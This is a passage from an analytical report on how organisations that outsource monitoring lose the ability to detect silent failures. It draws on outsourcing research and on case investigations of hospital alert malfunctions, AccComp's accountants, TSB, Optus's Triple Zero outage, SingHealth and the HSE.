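The aircraft study is a case study, so it cannot show how common or how large such losses are. It does suggest that a client is most exposed when its supplier's technology changes. A client may know enough to judge its current monitor but not the one that replaces it. Aircraft makers had years to catch up with digital controls, whereas a provider can replace the AI model behind a monitoring service in an afternoon.

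Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, used a survey and archival data to study banks that were adopting internet technology. Banks that relied more on outsourcing performed worse in the market and had weaker integrative capability, which is Weigelt's term for a firm's ability to use a new technology, fit it into its existing processes and build on it. The harm was smaller at banks with experience of earlier, related technology.

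Internet banking was new, so these banks had little skill in it to lose. They resemble newly qualified nurses who start work when the sepsis program is already in use. The finding about experience also fits Bainbridge's concern that automated systems depend on the skills of people who used to do the work by hand.

The study closest to the idea of an intelligent customer is by Handley (2012), who analysed 198 outsourcing projects. Firms that outsource often get rid of the staff and equipment that used to do the work, and so lose the ability to do it. In Handley's data, firms that lost more of this ability tended to have worse results from outsourcing and a less committed and cooperative relationship with the provider. Firms that had not properly assessed their own abilities beforehand tended to lose more.

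That last result suggests that working out what a team knows before closing it would be a cheap precaution. The result on relationships is harder to apply to monitoring, because a client that never questions its provider may get on very well with it but fail to catch its mistakes. The measurements may also be biased. If the same managers rated both the loss of ability and the success of the project, those who were unhappy with a project may have given it poor marks on both.

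### What outsourcing firms gain

Outsourcing research can bring a firm specialised equipment, new methods and people who work on nothing else. But the firm has to understand the results well enough to use them, and competitors may be able to buy the same expertise. Grimpe and Kaiser (2010), in *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition*, tested whether firms can outsource too much. They used three rounds of a German innovation survey, with 4,564 observations of 3,966 firms that had introduced new products. They measured success as the share of a firm's sales that came from products new to the market.

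They found that success rose with spending on outsourced research, levelled off and then fell. For firms that did no research of their own, success peaked when this spending equalled 87% of total sales. Hardly any firm spends that much. Among firms that outsourced any research, 90% spent no more than 4% of sales on it, and 99% spent no more than 38%.

Almost no firm was therefore on the downward half of the curve. Grimpe and Kaiser fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere if it flattens at all. The flattening also hardly mattered for most firms, because the curve is still about 95% as steep at 4% of sales as at the start. The study is good evidence that German firms gained from outsourcing research, but it only weakly supports the idea that outsourcing too much would hurt them.

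In-house research made outsourcing more useful, much as the argument about integrative capability predicts. It moved the peak only a little, to 90% of sales for a firm that spent more on its own research than 95% of the others, and to 96% for one that outspent 99%. But it made the curve steeper from the start, so firms with more in-house research gained more from each euro they spent on outsourcing. Working with many kinds of partner, such as customers and universities, had a similar effect.

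Firms can judge outsourced research more easily than outsourced monitoring. If a contract laboratory does poor work, the new product will probably fail in testing or in the shops, whereas a client with a poor monitoring provider may simply receive fewer alerts.

### Which firms outsource

Firms may be more likely to outsource technical work when they are already bad at it. A company with a poor patent department has good reason to hire outside lawyers, and it would have missed rivals' patents anyway. *In through the Out Door* (Borzekowski, 2004) examined 10,390 American credit unions (banks owned by their members) and found that a credit union's ability to use IT affected whether it outsourced its information systems. If the same was true of Weigelt's banks, outsourcing might not explain all of the difference between them.

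Reitzig and Wagner dealt with this problem by statistically comparing each firm with itself in other years. This keeps firms that were always bad at patents from distorting the result, but a firm that was losing interest in patents still could. Its managers might close the patent department, send the remaining applications to a law firm and stop filing oppositions. The loss of interest would then have caused both the outsourcing and the fall in oppositions. The researchers adjusted for the number and quality of each firm's applications, which should account for some of this effect, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out more complicated kinds of selection.

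They report that German firms filed more oppositions than firms from the smaller European countries. This is puzzling because few firms change nationality, so a method that compares each firm only with itself could not normally show such a difference. Some of the 27% might therefore come from comparing different firms.

Selection can also make outsourcing look less harmful than it is, if strong firms outsource more. In Grimpe and Kaiser's data, firms that outsourced research spent 8% of their sales on in-house research, compared with 6% for firms that did not. Grimpe and Kaiser observed each firm only 1.2 times on average, so they mostly had to compare different firms.

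### From patents to network monitoring

Reitzig and Wagner's data end in 2001, and patent search software has improved greatly since then. A firm that outsources its filing today might lose less than 27% if it paid for automatic alerts about rivals' patents, though it would then depend on another outside service to monitor those patents.

A hospital that outsources its network monitoring could lose more than the firms in the patent study did. Patents are public, so a firm that outsourced all its filing could still look up every patent its rivals owned. A hospital's IT lead may not be able to see the logs if the provider holds them, and intruders try to hide, which patent owners cannot do. But a security firm's job is to find attacks, whereas firms did not hire patent lawyers to look for threatening rivals, so the provider's detection may more than make up for what the hospital loses.

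The patent study also provides little evidence about silent failures. The outside lawyers were apparently doing their job rather well, and the study examined whether their clients got worse at a different one. It does not show whether those clients would have noticed if the lawyers had started doing bad work. Handley came closer by examining how well clients managed their providers, but did not test whether clients caught the providers' mistakes.

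Comparing the number of security breaches at firms that outsource and firms that don't would not be enough to show what firms lose by outsourcing, because a low count can mean good prevention or poor detection. The records would also have to show who discovered each breach, how long it had been going on, and whether the monitor was working at the time.

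## Case investigations: failures that went unnoticed inside organisations

By reconstructing a single failure, investigators can often work out how long it lasted, how it stayed hidden, what the people involved could see and who finally noticed. They cannot show how much outsourcing contributed, because they rarely have a similar organisation without outsourcing for comparison.

An organisation that missed a failure may have lost the ability to notice it, never had that ability, or had it and not used it. Refresher training helps people who have forgotten how to spot a fault, but it does little for those who could have spotted it and had no reason to look.

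### Four broken hospital alerts

In February 2013, the researcher Adam Wright was demonstrating the outpatient records system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. He wanted to show an alert for patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The alert suggests a thyroid test for anyone who has taken the drug for at least a year and has not been tested in the past year. It failed to appear for several test patients who met both conditions.

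Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault in an amiodarone alert to November 2009, when someone changed the system's internal code for the drug from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert, which kept checking for code 40.

The effect was very hard to see. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. New patients got the new code and no alert, but they would not have triggered one in their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore held steady for a year, then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

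The researchers estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a trend to the periods when the alert worked, allowing for weekends, and projecting it across the faulty period. They expected 33,293 alerts but found 23,519, a shortfall of 29%.

They then plotted the daily count of all 201 active alerts in the system, looked for odd patterns, and found three more malfunctions.

| Alert | What changed | Estimated effect | Duration | Who noticed |
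|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code | 9,774 alerts missing | Over 3 years | Wright, by chance |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Nobody on record, until the researchers plotted the data |
| All reminders | Programmers tidied the code during a software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Many users, immediately |
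| Antiplatelet drugs for patients with coronary artery disease | A drug classification service failed after a server restart | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users, almost immediately |

The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so far fewer patients than alerts were affected.

The lead alert failed because someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which answers should count. The system treated both conditions as false for every child, so the alert stopped. The matching alerts for children aged one, three and four continued as normal.

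In 2011 somebody removed the two conditions, again without recording it. That person may have noticed the problem or fixed it by accident while editing something else. The hospital's change log showed no edits to the rule since 2006, and its automatic audit log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore backup tapes to find out what had happened.

### Why a missing alert is hard to notice

During the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for a mammogram and a cervical smear. Any doctor who opened it could see that something was wrong. But when an alert fails to appear, the record looks the same to the doctor as that of a patient who doesn't need the alert.

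The amiodarone fault removed about eight alerts a day on average, spread over all the doctors who used the system. No single doctor, however skilled or attentive, could have noticed that without counting alerts across many patients. The gaps in Microsoft's security logs were hard to see for the same reason.

Users complained about the antiplatelet alert almost at once, but the hospital's technical teams still took weeks to find the cause. The alert relied on a separate service to recognise aspirin as an antiplatelet drug, and that service had begun to report that no drug was an antiplatelet.

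The hospital could have found its silent failures from the daily counts it already held. The gap in the lead alert was obvious as soon as somebody plotted them, but nobody seems to have had that job before Wright's failed demonstration. Wright and colleagues were also surprised to find that doctors and nurses often knew about malfunctions while the hospital's safety leaders and software developers mostly did not. The doctors and nurses who knew had either not passed the information on or not been asked.

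It is harder to say whether the doctors had lost anything, because the researchers counted alerts, not thyroid tests. A doctor who always remembered the test would have ordered it without an alert. But some doctors may well have taken the absence of an alert to mean that no test was due, as the medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment seem to have done.

Brigham and Women's had built this records system itself and employed people who could read the source code and interview the developers, yet one of its alerts still failed for more than three years. A long silent failure can therefore happen without outsourcing. Outsourcing would probably have made the investigation harder, since Wright and colleagues point out that a hospital with a commercial system might need its vendor's help to do the same work. These alerts also followed written rules, so an investigator could eventually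 find the line that was wrong, but there may be no such line when a hospital's predictive model starts to miss patients.

### How common broken alerts are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation, and 19 saw them at least once a year. None was totally confident that their checks would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

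The sample was small and came from a professional mailing list, and people who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. Still, the survey shows that Brigham and Women's was not an isolated case. It may also understate silent failures. Twenty-four of the officers had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, compared with nine through routine testing and six by reviewing reports on alert performance. If users rarely report missing alerts, hospitals that depend on users will mostly hear about more obvious faults.

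Later work found similar faults elsewhere. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, classified malfunctions from several organisations and found the same patterns across different records systems, often after software upgrades or changes to codes. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine cases involving the way a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or as eye drops. Some produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

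Hospitals have begun to look for broken alerts more methodically. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, developed a way to screen for them across a large healthcare system. They were mainly concerned with alerts that interrupt clinicians needlessly and that clinicians override. Nobody can override an alert that never appears, so a search that started from overrides would have found the antiplatelet fault but missed the amiodarone one.

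### An accounting firm that forgot a task

The alert investigations contain little evidence about skill. The best documented case of an organisation losing a skill comes from accounting. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which it calls AccComp. The researchers discovered the problem by accident, when three experienced accountants they were interviewing about automation said they were struggling with a task that software used to do for them. The researchers went back to find out why, and eventually held 25 interviews with 16 people, including staff at the company that made the software.

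The task was managing fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. A company's accounts spread the cost of a machine over several years, but the tax rules may spread it differently. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, and the accounts write off €10,000 in the first year while the tax return writes off €25,000. Somebody has to record the €15,000 difference, and track such differences every year for every asset. If nobody does, they pile up and become very hard to trace.

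In 2008 AccComp bought specialised software to handle the depreciation of its assets. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The software did the calculations, kept up with changes in the law and produced reports laid out like the tax office's form. Errors had been frequent, but they almost disappeared, as did most of the tax office's questions.

In 2015 the firm's senior managers decided to move everything to one central accounting system, which had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax agency and AccComp's clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets AccComp had produced. Nobody had been recording the depreciation differences. One accountant, whom the researchers call Amy, explained that staff had not known that the earlier software recorded them, or that anyone needed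 to. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker to trace the differences and correct the tax reports.

The software never malfunctioned, and everyone knew when it had gone, so in that sense this was a recognised interruption. But people can only take over tasks they know a machine was doing. Nobody at the firm remembered that the software did one of its tasks, so part of the interruption's effect went unnoticed.

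AccComp is a provider that does other companies' accounts. Its staff missed the error, but its clients and the tax agency caught it. This suggests that some clients still understood their balance sheets well enough to question the firm they paid to prepare them.

### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a feedback loop, adapted from a pattern the management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden". In this pattern, a quick fix relieves a problem but weakens people's ability to solve it properly. For example, someone who is always tired may drink more coffee and put off improving their sleep.

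Accountants at AccComp had a laborious task. They could make it easier by doing it attentively until they became fast and sure, which takes years, or by handing it to the software, which helped at once. They chose the software, and because it worked, they came to trust it completely and grew complacent. Their complacency weakened three habits.

The team stopped following what the software was doing. It had a function that explained its calculations, but they rarely opened it. Their team leader, John, said afterwards that they should have used it more.

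The accountants at AccComp also stopped keeping their knowledge up to date. The company made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and teaching the rest, and only encouraged the others to attend. Amy often stopped paying attention during the internal sessions because she assumed the software already handled whatever they covered.

They stopped checking the software's reports before sending them to the tax agency, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the agency had questions, an accountant called Mary copied and pasted the answers that the software suggested.

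With less practice in all three respects, the accountants became less skilled. As accountants lose skill, they find the manual task harder and the software more attractive, which further reduces their practice.

A similar loop operated across the firm. The software saved time and improved the results, so managers saw no business reason to make training compulsory or test anyone's skills. That gave the accountants even less reason to pay attention.

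Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that the explanation function, which might have been expected to protect people, partly did the opposite, because knowing that an explanation was available made them more comfortable about not reading it. If that is right, a client that buys an AI monitor with good explanations still has to make sure that somebody reads them.

### Why nobody saw the loss

Every sign the managers had was good. Reports were correct, the tax office had fewer questions, and the accountants had time for other work. These measures covered the accountants and the software together, so managers could not use them to see that the accountants' share of the work was shrinking to almost nothing. The success of outside lawyers could have misled firms in the patent study in the same way.

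The accountants could not see the loss either, because they had no reason to try the task unaided. John said that nobody recognised the danger at the time, and that everything was fine as long as they had the software.

The gaps in understanding differed from person to person. Sue had been at the firm for 15 years and had extensive experience of fixed assets, but she became unsure how to carry out the task. Amy and Mary, who had joined around the time the software arrived, could handle standard cases but had never learned the difficult ones. Carol, who ran the department and was highly proficient, was surprised to discover that her accountants could say only that the numbers in a tax report came from the software. She was skilled enough to expose the problem but apparently did not do so until the software was gone. The accountant in charge of training probably knew the most about the software,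 and left soon after the firm decided to drop it.

### Getting the skill back

To regain their skills, the accountants went back to old client records, which they could still open in the software, and extracted spreadsheets to try to work out how it had reached its figures. They read its manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments. AccComp ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The managers later automated some repetitive steps in the new system. Carol wanted teams to try to solve problems themselves before asking their leader.

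Recovery had therefore taken up to two years from the decision to drop the software and was still under way. This is a rough figure from interviews, but the formal models have no measured rate of recovery. Recovery also depended on AccComp keeping access to the old records. A client whose provider goes bankrupt, or cuts off access when the contract ends, might have much less to learn from.

Nobody tested the accountants before or during the seven years they used the software, so the evidence of their decline comes from people's memories. The accountants also wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard life was without it. The missing depreciation entries are more convincing evidence, because the tax agency and the clients noticed them independently.

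The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker than the evidence for the loss of skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues chose the loop after studying the interviews, and fitted it to a single firm. They then showed it to professional accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their work, but this did not test whether it is true. The interviews provide good evidence that checking weakened, but much weaker evidence for the final step, in which lower skill causes greater reliance. The firm's accountants could have come to rely on the software more simply because it kept being right.

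It isn't clear that buying the software was a mistake, either. AccComp had seven years of nearly error-free reports, then a painful but temporary recovery. Its clearer error was removing the software without first finding out everything it did.

### TSB's untested data centre

AccComp's accountants could have checked their software's reports, but a client may lack the information needed to do so. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers' records to a new computer platform. Many customers then had trouble using their accounts, and DatacenterDynamics reported that two million lost access to their current accounts. The bank received more than 225,000 complaints over the following year and paid £32.7 million in redress.

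According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from PRA to TSB Bank*, the regulator's formal decision on the case, TSB had outsourced the design, building and operation of the platform to IT subsidiaries of its Spanish owner, Sabadell, known together as SABIS. A contract with TSB covered design, building, testing and data transfer, so SABIS was responsible for testing what it had built.

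TSB later commissioned an independent review from the law firm Slaughter and May (2019). Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* reports that the firm's lawyers concluded the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and SABIS was not ready to run it. The platform used two data centres, but SABIS had recommended testing only one, to avoid interrupting cash machines. According to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*, the lawyers found that this lack of rigorous testing made it impossible to identify the problems in advance.

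Even the best engineers could not have found the fault in TSB's test results, because the tests covered only the first data centre and the fault was in how the second had been set up. Finding it required a measurement TSB did not have, rather than more skill in reading the existing ones.

There is also little sign that TSB had lost an ability, because the platform was a new version of Sabadell's own system and TSB's staff had no long experience of running it. The lawyers found that TSB's board had asked several pertinent questions but had failed to put certain "common sense challenges" to the bank's executives. A director can ask whether both data centres have passed the same tests without knowing anything about banking software.

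Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes TSB's former chief executive as saying that, if the findings were right, the decision to test only one data centre had been kept from him and the rest of the board. He had an obvious interest in disputing how much the board could have known, though TSB's chairman also thought the lawyers' account was incomplete. If the former chief executive was right, the provider had decided both what to test and how much to tell the client about it. Directors could still have asked about the second data centre, but no report they received would have prompted them to.

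The size of the project also made oversight harder. ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* (2019) reports that more than 70 suppliers and 1,400 people worked on it. To be an intelligent customer, TSB would have had to judge the work of a chain of suppliers, most of whom it presumably dealt with only through SABIS.

Once the platform was live, customers discovered that it was failing, so no monitoring was needed to detect the problem. The case is therefore evidence about how a client accepts a provider's work, and much weaker evidence about whether the client would notice the provider's later mistakes.

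### Fourteen hours of failed emergency calls

The Australian phone company Optus had people watching its network, and it had an alarm. It pays Nokia to work on the network. On 18 September 2025, Nokia's engineers were upgrading a series of firewalls, which control the traffic passing through a network. The first fifteen upgrades went well. For the sixteenth, an engineer isolated the firewall without first diverting its traffic.

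During the Optus outage, ordinary calls switched to another route automatically, but calls to 000, Australia's emergency number, did not. The fault lasted about 14 hours. According to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*, it may have affected 605 emergency calls, 455 of which appear not to have connected. Optus has linked the outage to two deaths, which coroners are still investigating.

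Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus's board, identified ten mistakes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a critical commentary by a software engineer, lists them with extracts from the review. Several of the mistakes concern what people could see while Triple Zero calls were failing.

Nokia and Optus each received an alert during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed theirs was a false alarm caused by the work. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia's command centre whether it was related to the upgrade, but nobody looked further. The engineers who checked the network after the upgrade did not notice that more calls were failing. Optus's monitoring of emergency calls combined figures from across the country, so it could not show that calls from particular regions were failing.

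Five people told an Optus call centre that they could not get through to 000, but the call centre did not pass on their warnings, according to AAP's *Optus sued by watchdog over triple zero network outage*. Optus and Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem.

Telstra, which runs the central service that answers emergency calls, also failed to notice the outage. When a phone's own network is unavailable, it should try to place an emergency call through another one, and calls from 66 of the affected numbers got through this way. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra told the Senate inquiry that 66 extra calls over 14 hours, across two states and a territory, were too few to stand out. Telstra also could not see a drop in emergency calls from Optus's network.

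### Two alarms with the same excuse

Two alerts and two teams would have been twice as safe only if each team's evidence had been independent, as it is in Gan and Gan's formula. Here both teams had the same innocent explanation available. Optus's engineers took their question to Nokia, the provider whose work had caused the fault, and accepted its view of the upgrade, so their own check added little.

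Optus was able to investigate but did not. It apparently had no regional view of emergency calls, however, and closer attention to the national total would not have provided one. Evidence from a single night cannot show whether Optus's engineers had lost skill, for instance after Nokia took on the work.

Schott blamed the mistakes on a lack of care and discipline. The commentary on Surfing Complexity objects that this is hindsight. The engineers carried out the procedure that Nokia had selected and three reviewers had approved. Isolating the firewall was meant as a precaution, and nobody had done it in the six previous upgrades of that type. The author also doubts that ignoring the alerts was as astounding as Schott thought, because signals in this kind of work are often ambiguous.

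Whether Schott's criticism is fair depends largely on how often an upgrade sets off a harmless alert. If all fifteen earlier upgrades had done so, most engineers would have dismissed the sixteenth alert, and the experiments on rare faults suggest that telling them to be more careful would not have helped much. If the earlier upgrades had set off no alerts, the criticism looks much fairer. The commentary's author could not tell from the review how ambiguous the alerts had been.

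Responsibility was also split between Optus and Nokia. Schott described their relationship as transactional and suggested considering a closer partnership for complex work. That might help engineers question each other sooner, but it might also make Optus more willing to accept Nokia's word, which was part of the problem that night.

The simplest test was to ring 000, but Australian rules discourage this by requiring phone companies to keep non-emergency calls to a minimum. Schott still recommended encouraging customers to test their own phones, while noting the conflict with the rules. Rules that exist for good reasons can therefore prevent a client from making the one check that needs no expertise.

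In July 2026 Australia's communications regulator took Optus to court, alleging that the company breached two obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). Both obligations concern connecting the emergency calls, so even a ruling against Optus may do little to establish whether the company should have noticed the failure sooner.

Another Optus outage disrupted voice calls in three states on 11 September 2026. It lasted 76 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026), and blocked 46 emergency calls, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). The outage would have been much easier to spot than a fault confined to 000 because it also affected ordinary voice calls, though Optus may have become better at noticing such failures too.

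### Failures that never become cases

Researchers and official reviewers examined AccComp, TSB and Optus because something had gone wrong. Companies rarely hire a law firm to review a migration that went smoothly, and journals are unlikely to publish interviews with accountants who lost their software and coped. These cases therefore cannot show what share of clients miss such failures, or whether clients that outsource miss more of them than organisations that do the work themselves.

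The hospital study comes closest to giving a rate, because Wright and colleagues looked at all 201 active alerts instead of waiting for complaints. At least two alerts, or 1%, had failed silently for more than two years. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers were looking for odd shapes on graphs, and a slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert is easy to overlook. They had found that one by chance before they drew any graphs. The figure also comes from a single hospital that built its own system.

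Selection also works in the other direction, because a silent failure that nobody discovers never becomes a case. If Wright had chosen a different alert for the demonstration, the thyroid reminders might have stayed missing for years. AccComp's accountants would probably still be sending correct reports that they did not understand if their managers had kept the software, and no researcher would have had a reason to write about them.

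## Managed security: fieldwork, incident records and surveys

Victims learn of some missed intrusions because a criminal who wants a ransom has to tell them about the break-in. Investigators can then review logs and emails to see what warnings the client's staff received beforehand and how they interpreted them.

### One alert, from the server to the client

Suppose that at 11.40 on a Thursday night, security software on a server at the hypothetical hospital detects Cobalt Strike, a program for controlling computers remotely. Penetration testers buy it legally, and criminals use it too. Investigators at Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, came across it more often than any other malicious program for five years in a row, but in 2025 it fell to fourth place (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026).

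Depending on its settings, the security software either blocks Cobalt Strike or only logs it. It also sends a record to the provider, whose tools turn the record into an alert. The analyst who opens the alert may have seen the program at another client that week and will know what it usually leads to, experience that few hospitals could match.

But the analyst can't tell from the logs whether the program is supposed to be there. If the hospital has hired penetration testers this week, the alert may be harmless. The IT lead may even have kept the test secret to see whether the provider would notice.

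The logs give the server's name, RAD-02, but don't show how much it matters. Somebody at the hospital knows whether RAD-02 holds the scans that surgeons open during operations or is a spare that nobody has used since March. The hospital can give the provider a list of its machines, but someone has to keep the list up to date, and a server that nobody remembered to list may have no security software.

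Suppose the logs also show that an engineer's account signed in to RAD-02 from Portugal eight minutes earlier. The provider can tell that this is unusual, because the account has never signed in from abroad before. A colleague would know that the engineer is on holiday in Portugal, and whether she would be likely to fix a scanner problem from her hotel.

The provider now has to reach someone who answers the phone at midnight, understands the message and has the authority to disconnect the server. A technician who has never heard of Cobalt Strike may run a virus scan, find nothing more and go back to bed. The technician may also tell the provider that the testers probably caused the alert. If that is wrong, the provider's analysts could dismiss the next such alert without calling.

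Gan and Gan's formula adds the staff's evidence to the monitor's, so each can partly replace the other. That doesn't fit this alert very well. Knowing that no penetration test is booked doesn't help the hospital until somebody reports Cobalt Strike, and then it settles whether the activity is a test or an attack. A better provider may therefore make this kind of in-house understanding more valuable, even while it makes the hospital's own skill at reading logs less valuable.

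### What a provider does better

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty all the time takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or nearly five after allowing for holidays, training and illness. Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services, had five people in its security operations team in 2021, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board. The whole team could just about have kept one analyst on duty around the clock, for an organisation with more than 70,000 computers and other devices. A provider can spread the cost of its night shift over hundreds of clients.

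Those clients also give the provider more experience. If a hospital suffers a serious intrusion once in five years, a provider with 300 similar clients deals with about 60 a year. This should make its analysts better at telling attacks from harmless events. But they also see more alerts of every kind, so the share that are real may be no higher than it would be for the hospital's own staff. In the baggage and mammogram experiments, people missed targets more often when targets were rare.

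The speed of attacks is another argument for buying the service. Criminals now often divide an attack, with one gang breaking in and another stealing data or demanding a ransom. Mandiant reports that the median time between the first gang's entry and the second gang's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It advises organisations to treat even minor alerts as urgent, which few could do at night without outside help.

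Mandiant sells such help. The 22-second figure measures how quickly one criminal passes access to another, who may then spend days or weeks looking around before doing any damage. A client that responds within an hour can still be in time. The figure is better evidence that a client can no longer count on a quiet period after the first break-in than that it must respond within seconds.

None of these figures shows whether clients with a provider detect attacks sooner than similar organisations that do their own monitoring. The staffing argument is strong enough without them, at least for clients that would otherwise have nobody watching at night.

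### What providers and customers report

For the master's thesis *Outsourced incident management services*, Reyes (2015) interviewed six large security providers, one emerging provider and an independent expert. The questions covered how outsourcing helps or hampers clients' own incident teams, and how contracts divide roles, responsibilities and penalties. Reyes concluded that both providers and customers faced multiple challenges. Reyes also points out that organisations that move their systems to the cloud may be able to respond to incidents there only through a third party.

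This method is useful for studying where a handover fails. It is much weaker for studying what clients lose, because most of the interviewees worked for firms that sell the service. A provider may notice that a client is slow to answer its calls, but it cannot know how many attacks the client's staff would have caught five years earlier.

Lewis (2015) surveyed customers for a doctoral dissertation, *Identifying Key Determinants of Service Provider Effectiveness*. It draws on agency theory, which covers cases where someone hires an agent who knows more than they do and may have different interests. Customers' ratings of their provider were related to the contract, to trust and to the gap between what the two sides knew. Customers who thought their provider was effective were also more likely to call the outsourcing a success.

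Lewis tested five hypotheses and found support for four. The fifth apparently concerned moral hazard, the risk that a provider slacks off when nobody can see. The lack of support for it is only weak evidence that providers don't slack off, because customers could report only what they had noticed. The link between trust and service ratings is also hard to interpret, since good service creates trust, but trusting customers may also rate the same service higher.

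Neither Reyes nor Lewis tested whether a client's staff detected fewer intrusions after outsourcing. There appears to be no before-and-after study of clients' own detection in network security. The closest evidence is the study of European patent departments, which measured the loss in a different job.

### Who notices an intrusion first

Mandiant publishes yearly figures on who first noticed the intrusions it investigates. The latest are based on more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025.

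| Who noticed first | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside body | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker, by announcing the attack | 14% | 14% | 44% |

(The 14% for 2024 is what remains after the other two figures.) Nearly half of the organisations in 2025 therefore learned of the intrusion from somebody else. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, takes the rise from 43% to 52% as a sign that organisations are getting better at seeing what happens on their own networks.

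That may be right, but the figures don't measure unaided detection. The table leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed. Suppose 200 intrusions occur, staff notice 52, outsiders and attackers reveal 48, and 100 stay hidden. Staff would have noticed 52% of the known intrusions but only 26% of the total. The sample also includes only organisations that called in Mandiant, which may differ a good deal from those that dealt with an intrusion quietly.

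Mandiant's summary is hard to apply to outsourcing, mainly because it doesn't make clear whether an alert from a hired provider counts as internal. If it does, the internal share could rise simply because more organisations bought monitoring, even as their own staff noticed less than before.

The median time that intruders stayed hidden also rose, from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes this largely to espionage cases and North Korean IT worker cases, which each had a median of 122 days. One malicious program, BRICKSTORM, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. A client that keeps its logs for 90 days, which Mandiant describes as standard, cannot go back to see how such an intruder got in, and so cannot learn what its staff or its provider overlooked.

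### SingHealth: a client without a view of its own

In 2018, attackers copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients from the database of SingHealth, a public healthcare group in Singapore. They also took records of the medicines dispensed to 160,000 of these patients, and repeatedly looked for the prime minister's records. A separate company, Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), ran the database and SingHealth's other IT.

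MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), a ministerial statement to parliament, summarises the findings of a committee of inquiry that heard 37 witnesses. The committee concluded that the theft was not inevitable, although the attackers were skilled and well resourced, probably had state backing, and got back into the network after IHiS staff had detected them. IHiS staff had noticed suspicious activity but lacked the training to understand it, and some of those with key roles in incident response failed to act in time, even when there were clear signs of an attack.

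According to the inquiry report quoted in *SingHealth cyber attack COI's 400-page report basically says attack could've been mitigated* (Lim, 2019), the manager responsible for responding to the SingHealth attack delayed reporting it for fear of the pressure that would follow and of raising a false alarm. One employee's worry about looking foolish had a similar effect to the threat of a fine, which formal models of provider incentives assume is why firms hide breaches.

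SingHealth, the client, was in no position to follow events, so the question of whether it could interpret what IHiS told it hardly arises. The committee found that SingHealth's managers had no independent view of the security risks, lacked expertise and resources, and were "wholly dependent on IHiS". The privacy regulator still held SingHealth partly responsible. It fined SingHealth S$250,000 and IHiS S$750,000, the highest penalties it had ever imposed (PDPC, 2019).

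The committee praised some IHiS staff who did notice the attack and follow it up. They were IT administrators who looked after the systems day to day. This suggests that running a system can teach people to recognise when something is wrong with it, even if security is not their job. But at SingHealth these administrators worked for the provider. A client that hands over the running of its systems may also give up this source of warnings, without deciding to outsource its security monitoring.

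The statement does not show that SingHealth once had this ability and lost it. There is also no reason to think that a hospital group monitoring its own network would have kept out the same attackers. The case is better evidence that a client has little protection when its provider hesitates.

The committee wanted boards and chief executives, rather than technical staff, to decide how to balance security against cost and convenience. That is sensible, but directors may have only the provider's information to base those decisions on.

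### Ireland: a warning that arrived in time

Ireland's HSE did receive warnings. PwC's review, which relied on documents and interviews, reconstructs them almost hour by hour.

On 18 March 2021, an HSE employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. On 31 March, the antivirus software on that computer recorded Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, a program for stealing passwords, but did not block them because it was set only to monitor. On 7 May it recorded Cobalt Strike on six servers, and again nobody at the HSE noticed.

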